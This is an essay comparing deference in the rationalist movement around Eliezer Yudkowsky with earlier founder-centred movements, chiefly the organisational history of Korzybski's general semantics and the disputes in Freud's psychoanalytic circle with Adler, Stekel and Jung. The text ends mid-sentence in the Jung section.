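# Founder-centred intellectual movements and deference among rationalists: general semantics, psychoanalysis, Objectivism and others

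## Why compare the rationalists with older movements built around a founder?

The rationalist movement is a loose community of people who want to reason and decide better than humans usually do. It formed in the late 2000s around the essays of one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American born in 1979 who dropped out of high school. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Over the next three years Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts on probability, the psychology of error, language, quantum physics and ethics. Readers call them the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order, and they later came out as a book. In early 2009, according to the EA Forum's short history of the site, he founded LessWrong as a forum where other people could write too, with these posts as its first content.

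Two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, developed alongside the forum. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, split off from MIRI in 2012. MIRI's work ties the rationalists closely to AI safety, the research field that deals with catastrophic harm from AI. Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to develop and spread the argument that AI could kill everyone, and many people first came across it on LessWrong.

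The name "rationalist" can mislead, because in the history of philosophy it means someone who ranks deduction above observation. The programmer Eric Raymond pointed out in *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021), an essay on the movement's forerunners, that the people on LessWrong are empiricists by that standard.

### The worry, and the reply to it

Members of a movement can praise independent thought and still take their conclusions from one writer. Yudkowsky himself made this point forcefully in *Guardians of Ayn Rand* (2007), where he asked how Objectivism, the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy, could celebrate reason and the individual and end up as a circle in which nobody questioned her. He thought it had happened through an ordinary process. In his account, admirers praised Rand more and more extravagantly, and she enjoyed it too much to stop them. She found that she could crush people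 who displeased her. When a personal quarrel split the circle, the moderates left and the most loyal members stayed.

On his account, the praise of reason did nothing to slow any of this. Followers who are told to justify their beliefs by reason, and not by agreement with the leader, will adopt whatever the leader says and produce a justification that other followers find reasonable.

If that is right, the problem is worse for rationalists than for a church. A churchgoer can admit without embarrassment to believing something on authority, but a rationalist has a strong motive to describe such a belief as their own conclusion, and may not know the difference. The founder can't tell either. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* (2009), Yudkowsky admitted that he could not tell why his long-time readers agreed with him.

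Some evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's opinions carry weight beyond his arguments. Ben Garfinkel made this case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post for the neighbouring effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He pointed to "Death with Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die soon, and which caused a stir despite containing no substantial new argument. That may show deference, but readers who had known the arguments for years might also have reacted to the news that their best-known advocate had lost hope. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not adequately supported his main claim, that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. He still maintained that the size of the risk matters, because funders and people choosing careers act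 on it, and a 5% chance of catastrophe calls for different choices than a 99% chance.

The essayist Sheon Han reported something milder in *Rat Traps* (2024): pious commentary on the Sequences, borrowed jargon, and a circle of blogs that cite one another. Han thought "fandom" described this better than "cult". He never took part in LessWrong or went to a meetup, so he was judging the movement's writing, which provides little evidence of how members reach their conclusions.

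One objection to the comparison is that every field has founders and classics, and people can read them without obeying them. Sociology students still read Durkheim and Weber, and nobody regards those students as members of a sect. Sociologists even chose their founders after the fact. Connell (1997), in *Why Is Classical Theory Classical?*, found that in 1896 the first professor of sociology at Columbia named Adam Smith as the founding father, while a speaker in London in 1904 gave the central place to Condorcet. The academic contemporaries of Durkheim and Weber did not regard either man as a giant.

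This shows that a canon can exist without a master, but it fits the rationalists imperfectly. Yudkowsky wrote the texts, founded the forum and is still alive to comment on how people read him. No later generation chose him from a list of candidates.

Rationalists also answer that they know the danger. In Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander granted that the early movement had some of the faults of past ones, and pointed to his own reviews of books about thinkers who had gone wrong. LessWrong's users maintain a page, *Criticisms of The Rationalist Movement*, that lists the cult charge among others. The page is some evidence of tolerance, since a group that punished criticism would be unlikely to index it. Yet Yudkowsky's argument about Rand applies to self-awareness as well, because knowing how other movements failed protects a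 group only if it changes what members do when someone disagrees with the founder.

### Terms for the comparison

A *founder-centred movement* is one whose members trace its method or doctrine to a single person and that person's writings. The word "cult" is too vague to use instead. The sociologist Roy Wallis, for example, used it only for loose groups that see themselves as one path to truth among several, and called a group that claims to be the only path a sect.

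*Deference* means holding a view because a trusted person holds it, without having checked the reasons. It is often sensible, as in Garfinkel's example of someone with ten hours to judge an application of nanotechnology, who would be foolish to ignore the people who have already studied it. People disagree about how much to defer. One commenter told Garfinkel that most effective altruists should defer to Yudkowsky more than they do, because people who can originate ideas are rare and a mixed record is to be expected from someone exploring new subjects. Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker is not necessarily a reliable source of probabilities. Both can be right, since a reader might rely on Yudkowsky to identify which dangers to consider and on others to estimate how likely they are.

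A *canonical text* is a work that members are expected to know and that settles or frames their disputes. The sociologist Peter Baehr distinguishes founders, who are people, from classics, which are exemplary texts, and says people confuse the two because a text usually has an author with a biography. The Sequences are the obvious rationalist example of a canonical text. A commenter under the Rand essay defended them as canon in the weak sense that newcomers have to engage with their ideas but may reject them. Even that may overstate their influence. In *Eric Raymond's Shortform*, a 2021 LessWrong thread, Raymond wrote as a semi-outsider that he had not read all of the Sequences and saw no sign that acceptance depended on doing so.

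A *schism* is a split that leaves two or more groups, each claiming the same founder or subject. After the Reformation, for example, Catholics and Lutherans both claimed to follow Christ. It is not a schism when a member leaves and drops the founder altogether.

*Institutionalization* is the transfer of authority from a person to lasting bodies such as institutes, journals and training schemes. LessWrong began as Yudkowsky's project, but the organisation Lightcone Infrastructure now owns it.

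A *dogmatic* movement, finally, is one in which the founder's claims cannot be revised and members lose standing if they dissent. A reading society for a dead novelist doesn't meet this definition, even if it never alters a word of the novels, because members can criticise them without losing friends. The philosopher Karl Popper described dogmatic schools in *The tradition of critical discussion*, a text from 1958. Such schools exist to hand on the founder's doctrine intact. They treat a new idea as heresy and expel its author, who usually replies that the founder meant it all along. The doctrine changes only when the change is presented as a restatement of what the founder really said.

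Popper's example is the Pythagoreans of ancient Greece. According to legend, one of them, Hippasus, drowned at sea for revealing that certain square roots are irrational. Popper did not much care whether the story was true, but he thought it captured the school's atmosphere. His counterexample is Thales, whose pupil Anaximander criticised him, apparently without a quarrel. Popper guessed that Thales had invited the criticism, based mostly on the absence of any report of a quarrel. That is weak evidence for events some 2,500 years ago, but the contrast between the two kinds of school is useful even if Popper guessed wrong.

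### Four questions

Deference happens inside people's heads and leaves few traces, but a movement's arrangements leave records such as wills, copyrights, certificates and letters of expulsion. Four questions about these arrangements apply to any founder-centred movement.

1. *Who may revise or publish the founder's texts?* Heirs who control the papers also control what later readers can learn about the founder's doubts and changes of mind.
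2. *Who certifies members or practitioners?* If people need a certificate to earn their living, those who grant it can enforce a doctrine without having to argue for it.
3. *What happens to those who disagree?* They may get a published reply, or they may lose their friends, their income and their membership.
4. *What outside evidence could overturn a doctrine?* "Outside" means evidence from people who do not owe their standing to the movement, for instance an experiment in someone else's laboratory. Yudkowsky's model here was physics, where Newton fell to Einstein and every ambitious student hopes to dethrone somebody.

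A movement could do well on all four questions, with open texts, no certificates and no expulsions, and its members could still adopt most of the founder's beliefs out of deference.

### Which movements belong in the comparison?

Raymond started his 2021 thread to ask whether LessWrong's readers wanted an essay on their forerunners. A commenter asked in reply what the rationalist community's reference group is and how such groups typically end. The commenter guessed that a strong personality wins fans, publishes a lot of books and adds an idiom or two to the language, and that the fans go on praising the books after the founder dies.

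The idea of a reference group, or reference class, comes from research on forecasting. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained how the idea arose. About fifty years before the interview, Kahneman was writing a school textbook with colleagues, and he asked each of them to write down privately when they would finish. Every answer fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven years or more. He had known this but had not thought to apply it to his own project.

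In that story the right class was obvious, and the expert could recall a fair number of cases. Kahneman added that the right class is often not obvious. For a new film, it could be the director's earlier work or other films of the same genre. He advised trying several classes and thinking harder if the results differ.

The 2013 LessWrong thread *Anyone tried to use the outside view on our rationalist community?* contains several suggestions for groups to compare the rationalists with. The forecasts for the community differ widely depending on which group is chosen.

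| Comparison group | What commenters expected of it |
|---|---|
| Cults | The group dies with its members, survives by constant recruiting, or becomes a religion that people can combine with ordinary life |
| Schools and universities | They win a secure place in society, fill up with average people and lose their drive |
| Self-help seminars | Speakers earn their rewards by sounding good, whether or not anyone improves |
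| Early Buddhism, Greek philosophy | Nobody can match the first geniuses, and within a few centuries dogmatic offshoots take over |

A commenter in Raymond's thread preferred to see LessWrong as carrying on the work of Francis Bacon and the Royal Society, and on that comparison one would expect it to lead to something like modern science. All of these comparisons are reasonable, since the rationalists share something with each group, whether a charismatic writer, a wish to teach, paid workshops or a respect for experiment. But choosing which of these traits defines the class largely determines the forecast before anyone looks at the history.

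Raymond himself chose general semantics, which Alfred Korzybski founded in the 1930s to cure errors of thought that come from language, as the last really comparable group. Another commenter listed defining traits, including novel jargon, required writings and a claim to solve almost any problem with a few tricks, and argued that the followers of the physicist David Deutsch fit the list too. Raymond replied that he had been looking out for rationality training since about 1975 and had never heard of such a following, which he took as a sign of its small impact. The exchange also shows that any such list is biased toward movements people have heard of, since groups that faded early or were absorbed into ordinary scholarship rarely come to mind.

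Political scientists know a sharper form of the same error. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) examined the claim that repressing organised labour helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had found controls on labour in five fast-growing countries: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for repression. Among the East Asian cases alone, differences in repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider set, the figure fell to 7% and the relationship was slightly negative. The earlier studies had left out slow-growing countries, which repressed labour just as often.

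Only a comparison of movements that ended differently can show which features made a difference. Objectivism and Dianetics, the self-therapy from which Scientology grew, became sects, and each had a forceful founder, a private vocabulary and paid courses. General semantics and psychoanalysis had all three features too, but general semantics faded and psychoanalysis became a profession, though a divided one. A study that looked only at the sects could mistakenly blame those features for how they turned out.

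Even a well-chosen handful of older movements cannot yield an honest percentage estimate for the rationalists. The curriculum expert could give Kahneman one because the teams he was comparing were all trying to do the same job. A school of therapy, a novelist's philosophy and a web forum differ from one another about as much as any of them differs from the rest of society. The rationalists' founder is also still alive, so their succession has yet to happen. The older cases can at least show the order of events, such as whether the heirs closed the canon before or after the dissenters left.

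## What happened to general semantics after Korzybski?

Alfred Korzybski was a Polish engineer who moved to America in 1915. In *Science and Sanity* (1933) he argued that much human misery comes from faulty reactions to words and other symbols, and that people can train themselves to react better. He called this system general semantics. The name is confusing because linguists use "semantics" for the study of what words mean, while Korzybski meant a person's whole response to what is happening around them, including the response of the nervous system.

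General semantics still has an institute, courses and a quarterly journal. But according to the linguist Fill in *The Language Impact*, its membership peaked around 1970 and many scholars no longer regard it as a serious school. Its members argued early and openly about whether they owed their loyalty to the subject or to Korzybski.

### What Korzybski taught

Korzybski's most famous sentence is that a map is not the territory. He illustrated it with three cities. Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw, so a map that puts Paris in the middle will send travellers the wrong way, while a map with the right order is useful because its structure matches the territory's. Even the good map is not a copy of the territory, though he at first only implied this, according to the essay *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*. He thought words were maps in this sense, and that people keep mistaking them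 for the things they describe.

The English professor Allen Walker Read described the scheme behind this in *The Relation of Semiotics to General Semantics* (1987). In this scheme, the world is a process with more features than anyone can perceive. A person picks up some of these and sees an object, then selects some of the object's features and attaches a label. The person then builds generalisations, inferences and theories on the label. Korzybski called this *abstracting*, and every step drops detail. *Consciousness of abstracting* means remembering that detail is missing and checking the theory against events.

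To make this a habit, Korzybski recommended five small changes to language: numbering words, dating them, adding "etc." as a reminder that something is missing, putting quotation marks around untrustworthy words such as "truth", and using hyphens to join what ordinary language splits, as in "space-time". Kodish's generally sympathetic biography, *Korzybski* (2015), notes that all five occur in *Science and Sanity* but that he listed them as a set only in later papers.

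Numbering and dating are the main extensional devices. In *extensional devices*, Kenyon (2007) narrows the generalisation "Grass is green" to "This grass is green now." With a number and a date, that could become "Grass₁ (the front lawn, May 1938) is green." This does not imply that grass₂, on a dry hillside, is green too, or that the front lawn will still be green in August. The same habit is more useful with a sentence like "Smith is a liar", because a lie that Smith₁ told in 1920 does not show that Smith₁ is lying in 1938, and Smith₁ may have a truthful brother, Smith₂.

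### The Institute and the Society

Korzybski founded the Institute of General Semantics in Chicago in May 1938, with $25,000 from Cornelius Crane, the heir to a plumbing company. The first seminar was twelve evening lectures over six weeks. Levinson (2013), in *A Brief History of the Institute of General Semantics*, counts about six seminars a year in Chicago after that, and the fees barely kept the Institute going. The novelists Robert Heinlein and William Burroughs and the psychologist Abraham Maslow attended Institute events over the years. Stockdale (2003), in *The Institute and the Society*, reports that by 1940 students or professors from 138 colleges had come to seminars, and the Institute had sold 3,000 copies of *Science and Sanity* without advertising.

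Korzybski's *Science and Sanity* was hard to read, and other writers soon produced easier versions. The most successful was S. I. Hayakawa, a young professor of English, whose *Language in Action* became a Book-of-the-Month Club selection in 1941. In the preface to the revised edition, *Language in Thought and Action*, he distinguished refining the basic formulations, a job for specialists, from translating what was already known into usable terms, which was where his own talent lay.

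In 1942 Hayakawa, the speech pathologist Wendell Johnson and other students of Korzybski set up a separate Society for General Semantics. One of its stated purposes was to raise money for the Institute. Members paid at least ten dollars a year, of which the Society kept five and owed the rest to the Institute. In August 1943 the Society launched a journal, *ETC: A Review of General Semantics*, with Hayakawa as editor. The Society then had 150 charter members, 130 of whom had attended Korzybski's seminars.

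### Money and authority

The plan to support the Institute from dues failed quickly. Johnson (1947), in *Report of the Retiring President of the Society for General Semantics*, put the total paid to the Institute in five years at $4,466.25, with nearly $1,000 still owing. He thought the arrangement had hurt the Institute, because members who paid their dues believed they had done their share. The payments were also endangering the Society.

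In mid-1945 the Society started to offer membership from four dollars a year. It was entitled to keep the first five dollars of a member's dues, so the Institute would get nothing from the new members. Kodish treats this as a breach of the by-laws, which he says required a vote of all members. That looks doubtful, because the charter that Johnson reprinted seems to require only notice to the members and a two-thirds vote at a directors' meeting, and the Society's secretary had written to members about a proposed change that April. The members did vote in 1946, when they ratified a new constitution by 271 to 13 over Korzybski's protests. Under it, the Institute would receive money only if two-thirds of the Society's board agreed. Johnson called the change "a simple case of changing the map to fit the territory."

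This was serious for the Institute, which earned about three-quarters of its income from seminar fees, consultations and sales in the year to May 1946. Korzybski therefore had to keep lecturing to pay the bills. In 1947 the Institute began to sell its own memberships, using the mailing list it had been lending to the Society.

The quarrel over authority was more personal. Korzybski was a consulting editor of *ETC* and expected Hayakawa to consult him. In March 1944 he complained that he had to guess what would be in the next issue. Two years later Hayakawa and his assistant editor, the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, printed a five-page glossary of general semantics without first showing it to him, although both lived a few blocks from the Institute. Korzybski wrote that practically every definition missed the point of his life's work. In 1947 he resigned as consulting editor, protesting that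 *ETC* was degenerating into "just another magazine".

Hayakawa dismissed the Institute's courses as "religious indoctrination", and said in a 1990 interview that some students had made general semantics a kind of cult and that Korzybski had surely encouraged it. Kodish replies that Hayakawa never sat through a complete seminar and tended to fall asleep in the lectures, which bored him because he had heard it all before. Kodish points out that general semantics itself teaches that no two lectures are the same (lecture₁ is not lecture₂). Rapoport remembered that when Korzybski first spoke to him, he assumed Rapoport had read *Science and Sanity* and asked only how many times.

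Both sides were airing grudges, and most of Hayakawa's and Rapoport's testimony dates from decades later. Korzybski's response to dissent is easier to establish. He complained and resigned, but he also congratulated Johnson on his popular book, *People in Quandaries*, and put it on the Institute's sales list during the dispute over money. The Institute later invited Johnson to join its board. It is hard to know how much of this was tolerance, because Korzybski had little to threaten anyone with. Hayakawa and Johnson had university posts and the Society owned the journal, so nobody's living depended on his approval.

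### Did the subject outlast the man?

In 1949 the Society's president, Francis Chisholm, stood for re-election on a plan to unify the Society and the Institute. The Institute supported him, as did every member of the Society's six-person board except Hayakawa and Rapoport. Hayakawa ran against Chisholm and won. In a letter during the campaign, he argued that general semantics was bigger than Korzybski, just as relativity is bigger than Einstein, and that the Society, "built on the subject and not the man", would survive as long as the subject did.

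Korzybski collapsed while counselling a student and died a few hours later, on 1 March 1950. For the next twenty years Hayakawa seemed to be right. The figures below come from Johnson and Stockdale.

| Date | Society | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | 150 charter members | no membership scheme |
| June 1945 | 290 members; *ETC* circulation about 540 | no membership scheme |
| May 1947 | 1,025 members; *ETC* circulation about 1,500 | begins its own scheme |
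| 1949 | 1,800 members and 400 subscribers | |
| 1950s and 1960s | growing | steady at 700–750 members |
| December 1968 | *ETC* paid circulation 9,152 | |

Hayakawa gave up the editorship in 1970, after becoming president of San Francisco State College, where he became nationally known for confronting student protesters. He was later elected a US senator. Both organisations lost members steadily from about then on, and by October 2003 the Society had run out of cash.

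The Institute had shrunk too. Korzybski's first seminar-workshop, planned for 6 to 28 July, offered 36 hours of lectures and 50 of workshops, according to Kodish. Later ones lasted twelve days, then eight, then a weekend. The 2004 calendar in the Institute's newsletter, Time-Bindings (2003), lists three weekend seminars, one six-day workshop and a three-day conference on teaching. But the Institute had money, because several supporters had left it large bequests. Two of these supporters were Allen Walker Read and his wife Charlotte Schuchardt Read, who had been Korzybski's secretary and executor.

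The two bodies merged officially in January 2004, under the Institute's name. In 2007 the director and some trustees proposed handing everything over to Texas Christian University to save money, but most trustees refused. Volunteers have run the Institute since 2011.

Hayakawa's prediction failed, since people still teach the subject and the Society is gone. The Institute, which was built around Korzybski, survived partly because people who had been close to him left it their money. The Society may also have depended on one man, Hayakawa, since its decline began around the time he left. But the Institute, which Hayakawa had never run, began to lose members at about the same time, so something else was probably hurting both.

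### Why did it fade?

Effective altruists and rationalists looking for lessons have suggested eight causes for the decline of general semantics: the split, courses that did not work, the loss of a charismatic leader, too few people who mastered the method, a method not worth mastering, too little for members to do, ideas available elsewhere, and a shortage of money. The record supports some much better than others.

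The split left two small organisations asking the same people for money, but the Society's audience grew about fourfold in the two decades after the merger plan failed. That growth is evidence against the split as the cause of the decline, and against Korzybski's death as at least a direct cause. Either event could have done slow damage, but nobody has explained why it would have taken twenty years to show.

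Shortage of money is the best documented of the eight. Kodish, Stockdale and Levinson all describe an Institute that had barely enough money to operate. It is less clear what more money could have achieved. The bequests, which may have come fifty years too late, paid for a building and kept the organisation alive, but the trustees were discussing a university takeover within a few years.

In 1947 the Society had eleven local chapters, from Los Angeles to Sydney, as well as a book club and a lecture series in Chicago that drew an average of 750 people a night. The idea that members had too little to do therefore doesn't fit the early years well, though this activity may have dwindled later.

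The most quoted evidence on mastery of general semantics comes from Marjorie Kendig, Korzybski's education director and later his successor at the Institute. In *Reflections on the State of the Discipline, 1968*, after 34 years in the movement, she guessed that she had known about 30 people who had "in some degree adequately, by my standards" mastered the system. She thought that she and Korzybski had made a great error, out of financial necessity, by encouraging people to spread the word before thoroughly training a small number of them.

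The figure of thirty is one person's guess, from a note that she wrote to vent her frustration and later called "unfinished" and "offhand". It also depends on her own standard, and she was critical of the popularisers. A stricter judge might have counted fewer people, and Hayakawa might have counted thousands. Still, the estimate shows that the movement's senior teacher did not believe its teaching had worked on most students.

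Irving Lee, who taught speech at Northwestern University and had helped to found the Society, made a similar criticism. He compared the students to golfers who went to lectures but only occasionally applied what they had heard when they were out on the course. In Lee's view Korzybski had worked out the principles but had never set up an equally thorough programme of training and testing. Without such tests nobody could tell whether the seminars made people saner, or whether a graduate reasoned any better than someone who had spent the same weeks learning statistics. The claims that the courses failed and that mastery was not worth the trouble are therefore plausible but unproven. Hayakawa's own habits lend them some support. Asked in 1990 whether people should carry general semantics with them all the time, he answered that they would have to be more obsessed than he had ever been.

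### Did the movement stop revising itself?

A further explanation on LessWrong is that general semantics began as a science to improve on and hardened into doctrine, while pseudoscience crept in. Some of the Institute's own writing supports the first part. In *On Updating an Open-Ended System* (1971), Kendig proposed to update *Science and Sanity* only by adding monographs, whose authors would first have to train in the method. (Rationalists, by comparison, have cut the Sequences to about half their length.) She had noticed that people who called Korzybski outdated tended to be less well trained. She quoted a neurosurgeon, Russell Meyers, who had just finished the book for the eighth time and thought any changes to it would be trivial.

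Kendig's main argument was that the system rests on negative premises, such as that no two things are identical in every respect, and so would still hold if physics produced an entirely new picture of the world. That may well be true, but people can learn very little about the world from a principle that is compatible with any possible discovery, and no outside experiment could count against it. Korzybski had expected someone to supersede his work. Kendig thought he had been too modest, and so was less open to revision on this point than he was.

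Only part of the movement "hardened into doctrine." Hayakawa and Rapoport freely rewrote Korzybski's terms in a journal with a much larger audience than the Institute's. Even loyal followers gave up some of his neurology. General semantics does not meet the test for a dogmatic movement, because dissenters kept their standing and one became president of the Society.

### Gardner's attack and the replies

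The best-known critic of general semantics was the science writer Martin Gardner, who spent most of a chapter on Korzybski in a 1952 book on pseudoscience. The book sold badly, according to Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002), but a 1957 reissue, *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, became a classic of the sceptical movement and is the only place many readers have encountered general semantics.

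Gardner called *Science and Sanity* a "repetitious mish-mash" of sound ideas from abler thinkers, confused ideas and dubious neurology. Korzybski had explained the health benefits of his training with a theory about the cortex and the thalamus that his followers had since discarded. gjm, a LessWrong commenter who quoted the chapter at length, came away with the impression that the good parts were not original. *Semantics* (1938), an article in *Partisan Review*, had already described the book as a diffuse popularisation, and had mocked the notion that bad linguistic habits cause wars and prostitution as an inverted belief in verbal magic.

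Yet Gardner classed general semantics as a "borderline" case that might have considerable scientific merit, and ranked it well above Dianetics. Kodish misses this in his reply, *Changing Reputations*, when he complains that Gardner could not tell Korzybski from a flat-earth enthusiast. His better objection is that Gardner looked for the character traits of a crank, although the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The reply contains no evidence that the training works, which is what a sceptic would want.

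Others have answered Gardner more effectively by accepting part of his criticism. In the thread gjm started, one commenter defended *Science and Sanity* as a synthesis, which nobody should expect to be full of discoveries. Another argued that Korzybski repeated himself deliberately to change his readers' habits. When gjm asked what a well-read LessWrong user would learn from the book today, the first commenter conceded that someone who knew the Sequences might not need it.

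### Absorbed or forgotten?

A kinder account of the decline is that the ideas succeeded so well that they no longer needed a movement. Garner (2026), in *Garner the Grammarian*, holds that the core principles persist in linguistics, communication studies and media literacy. There is decent evidence of influence on therapy. Albert Ellis, who developed one of the first cognitive behavioural therapies, acknowledged Korzybski's influence and wrote an article on the connection. The influence on science fiction is even clearer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *General Semantics* traces it through the magazine editor John W. Campbell to several writers, above all A. E. van Vogt, whose *The World of Null-A* has a non-Aristotelian superman as its hero. According to the same entry, Dianetics probably borrowed from the movement too.

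The case is harder to make for the academic fields. If Korzybski took his sound ideas from other people, as Gardner thought, finding those ideas in a media literacy course does not show that they came from him. Histories of communication research are little help, since Cole and Pelaprat (2017) found that they left general semantics out almost completely. Kodish blames embarrassment, and tells of a behavioural scientist who withdrew an article from a collection on general semantics for fear of harming his career. Embarrassment could explain why borrowers don't cite Korzybski, but without citations the borrowing is nearly impossible to check.

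Even if other fields absorbed general semantics, that would be only a partial success by Korzybski's own standard. He wanted a unified discipline that would reform all the others, and people who practised it. A few useful habits in therapy and English teaching are worth having, but they don't amount to such a discipline.

### The line to the rationalists

Rationalists are one group that does acknowledge its debt to Korzybski. In *Rationalism before the Sequences*, Raymond recalls that his grandfather gave him *People in Quandaries* in the 1970s, and that it was the first really actionable advice on reasoning he had found. When he later read Yudkowsky's early essay "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality", he recognised its references to making one's map reflect the territory as a deliberate allusion to Korzybski. He credits Yudkowsky with presenting the old ideas better and adding much that nobody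 knew in the 1930s.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that he endorsed the history on the whole, though not every line. He mainly objected that Raymond had attributed to him the view that a statement means whatever future observations it predicts. Yudkowsky rejected this view because he thinks it is meaningful to say that galaxies still exist after they have moved too far away for anyone to observe.

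In his reading list, Raymond put an asterisk beside the works that Yudkowsky reported having read. Hayakawa's book, *The World of Null-A* and "Gulf", a Heinlein story about people who train themselves to think better, all have one, but *Science and Sanity* does not. Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalists, seems to have met general semantics through a populariser and two pieces of science fiction, and so through the popularising that Kendig regretted.

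The connection to organised rationality training is weaker. Someone once asked CFAR, whose workshops resemble Korzybski's seminars, whether it had studied how general semantics failed. CFAR replied that general semantics was in some sense a precursor, but that its effect had been mostly indirect and that it would be misleading to call CFAR heavily influenced by it. A former employee had read a good deal about the movement and mentioned it often, but the person replying knew of no other direct influence.

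## How did Freud and his circle police psychoanalytic doctrine?

Korzybski could do little to followers who disagreed with him. Sigmund Freud (1856–1939), the Viennese doctor who created psychoanalysis, had much more power because his movement had its own journals and association, and because for most of his life he decided who was an analyst.

Psychoanalysis is both a treatment for neurosis and a theory of the mind. Patients say whatever comes into their heads, and the analyst looks for wishes and memories that they have pushed out of awareness. Freud called this pushing away *repression*, and he traced most of what people repress to the sexual life of early childhood. He based the theory on two observations. When the work gets close to something repressed, patients' memory fails or they start to argue (*resistance*). They also come to love or hate the analyst for reasons that have little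 to do with the analyst (*transference*).

### From a discussion group to an association

In 1902 Freud invited Wilhelm Stekel, Alfred Adler and two other men to discuss his work every Wednesday. The idea probably came from Stekel, a former patient, according to the official history of the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA). By 1908 the group had fourteen members and called itself the Vienna Psychoanalytic Society.

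It is hard to know how freely the circle argued. Cooper-White thinks the usual course of the evenings strengthens the impression that members deferred to Freud. Ernst Federn, in *Minutes of the Vienna Psychoanalytic Society*, maintains that the circle always debated Freud's observations and theories, some of which Freud held back for ten years before publishing. Federn was hardly neutral, since his father was Freud's deputy in the society. Still, both accounts could be true, since members could have argued all evening and then waited for Freud's opinion.

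In March 1910, at a congress in Nuremberg, Freud and the Hungarian analyst Sándor Ferenczi turned this loose following into the IPA. In *The History of the Psychoanalytic Movement*, Freud (1914) explained that he had feared abuses once psychoanalysis became popular, and wanted a body with the standing to declare, "With all this nonsense, analysis has nothing to do; this is not psychoanalysis." He also wanted a successor, and chose the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Gustav Jung, who was talented and energetic. Freud hoped that a leader who was neither Viennese nor Jewish would stop the public from seeing psychoanalysis as specifically Jewish.

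Ferenczi presented the plan. According to *The unconscious sibling rivalry in psychoanalytic institutions* (Reghintovschi, 2025), he imagined the association as a family whose father would have "no dogmatic authority" and would listen to criticism. But he also recommended safeguards for doctrine, which the president would control, and disparaged the Viennese analysts. They protested so fiercely that the congress had to postpone the discussion until the next day. Adler said he feared "a censorship and limitation of scientific freedom".

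The Viennese accepted Jung as president after winning a concession that the president would serve for two years and the association's seat would be wherever the president lived. The congress then adopted the bylaws that Freud and Ferenczi had drafted, with some changes. The association's declared aim was to further "the science of psychoanalysis as founded by Freud", which committed it to Freud himself as well as to the subject.

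To calm the Viennese, Freud also handed the chair of their society to Adler and let Adler and Stekel edit a new monthly, the *Zentralblatt*, over which Freud kept a veto. *Internationale Psychoanalytische Kongresse 1908-1918* (Diercks, 2010) reprints a letter in which Freud admitted that liking Adler was not his reason for promoting him. He hoped the post might oblige Adler to help defend their common ground.

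### Adler and Stekel

Freud explained neurotic symptoms as disguised expressions of sexual wishes repressed in the past, whereas Adler explained them by the purpose they served. Adler thought that people start life feeling inferior, often because of some bodily weakness, and that neurotic symptoms help them to feel secure or superior. For example, someone who is too anxious to leave the house may be using the anxiety to keep the whole family looking after them. Adler called the striving for dominance the *masculine protest*, and thought that even sex could be a way to dominate.

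Freud agreed that patients gain something from their symptoms, but he thought Adler had mistaken a by-product for the cause. He compared the ego in Adler's theory to a circus clown who pretends that everything in the ring happens on his orders.

Early in 1911 the Vienna society spent four evenings debating Adler's views. Freud arranged the debate, according to MacDiarmid and MacDiarmid. Adler then resigned as chairman, and Stekel, his deputy, resigned with him. In a letter to Jung on 3 March, which Diercks quotes, Freud reported that Adler himself had called his new teachings incompatible with leading the group. Freud resumed the leadership after what he called a failed experiment, and kept it until 1938.

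In June Adler left both the journal and the society. The journal announced that he had withdrawn voluntarily, and Adlerpedia's *Individual Psychology/Adlerian Psychology* gives the same account. But Freud later wrote, in the philosopher Walter Kaufmann's translation, "I got Adler to resign from the editorship". Freud had little reason to invent this, so he probably forced Adler off the journal. Adler's departure from the society looks more like his own choice.

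Three members, David Bach, Franz von Hye and Stefan von Maday, followed Adler out, according to psyalpha's *1909-1918*. They met as the Society for Free Psychoanalytic Research, a name that implied research under Freud was not free. Adlerpedia reports that Freud soon issued a decree against members who took part in the new group, and more of them left in October. MacDiarmid and MacDiarmid say that six of the 35 members went with Adler, while other accounts say nine. Both figures could be right if three left in June and six in the autumn.

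Adler's break with Freud was a schism until Adler dropped the word "psychoanalysis" and called his teaching Individual Psychology. Freud wrote that he was thankful for the change, because outsiders had been unable to tell the two kinds of psychoanalyst apart.

Stekel remained at the *Zentralblatt* as sole editor, and in 1912 he and Freud fell out too. Freud declined to explain the quarrel in public. He cut his ties with the journal and started a replacement in January 1913 with the help of almost all his collaborators. Korzybski also left a journal that displeased him, *ETC*, but it did very well without him. Freud could ruin a journal's standing by leaving it, which gave him more power over editors than the veto did.

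### Jung

Jung was harder to deal with because he was president of the IPA and edited the movement's yearbook. He had also been so devoted to Freud that in 1907, as Cooper-White notes, he confessed that his veneration had the character of a "religious" crush.

Freud and Jung came to disagree about *libido*, which Freud used to mean the energy of the sexual drive and Jung came to use for mental energy in general. Jung's broader definition changed the meaning of the Oedipus complex, a small child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other. Freud thought the desire was real and stayed alive in the unconscious. In Jung's version, as Freud summarised it, the complex was symbolic. The mother stood for something unattainable that a person must give up, and the father for an inner figure whose influence they must escape. Neurosis, in this version, came less from childhood than from a present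 "life-task" that the patient was avoiding.

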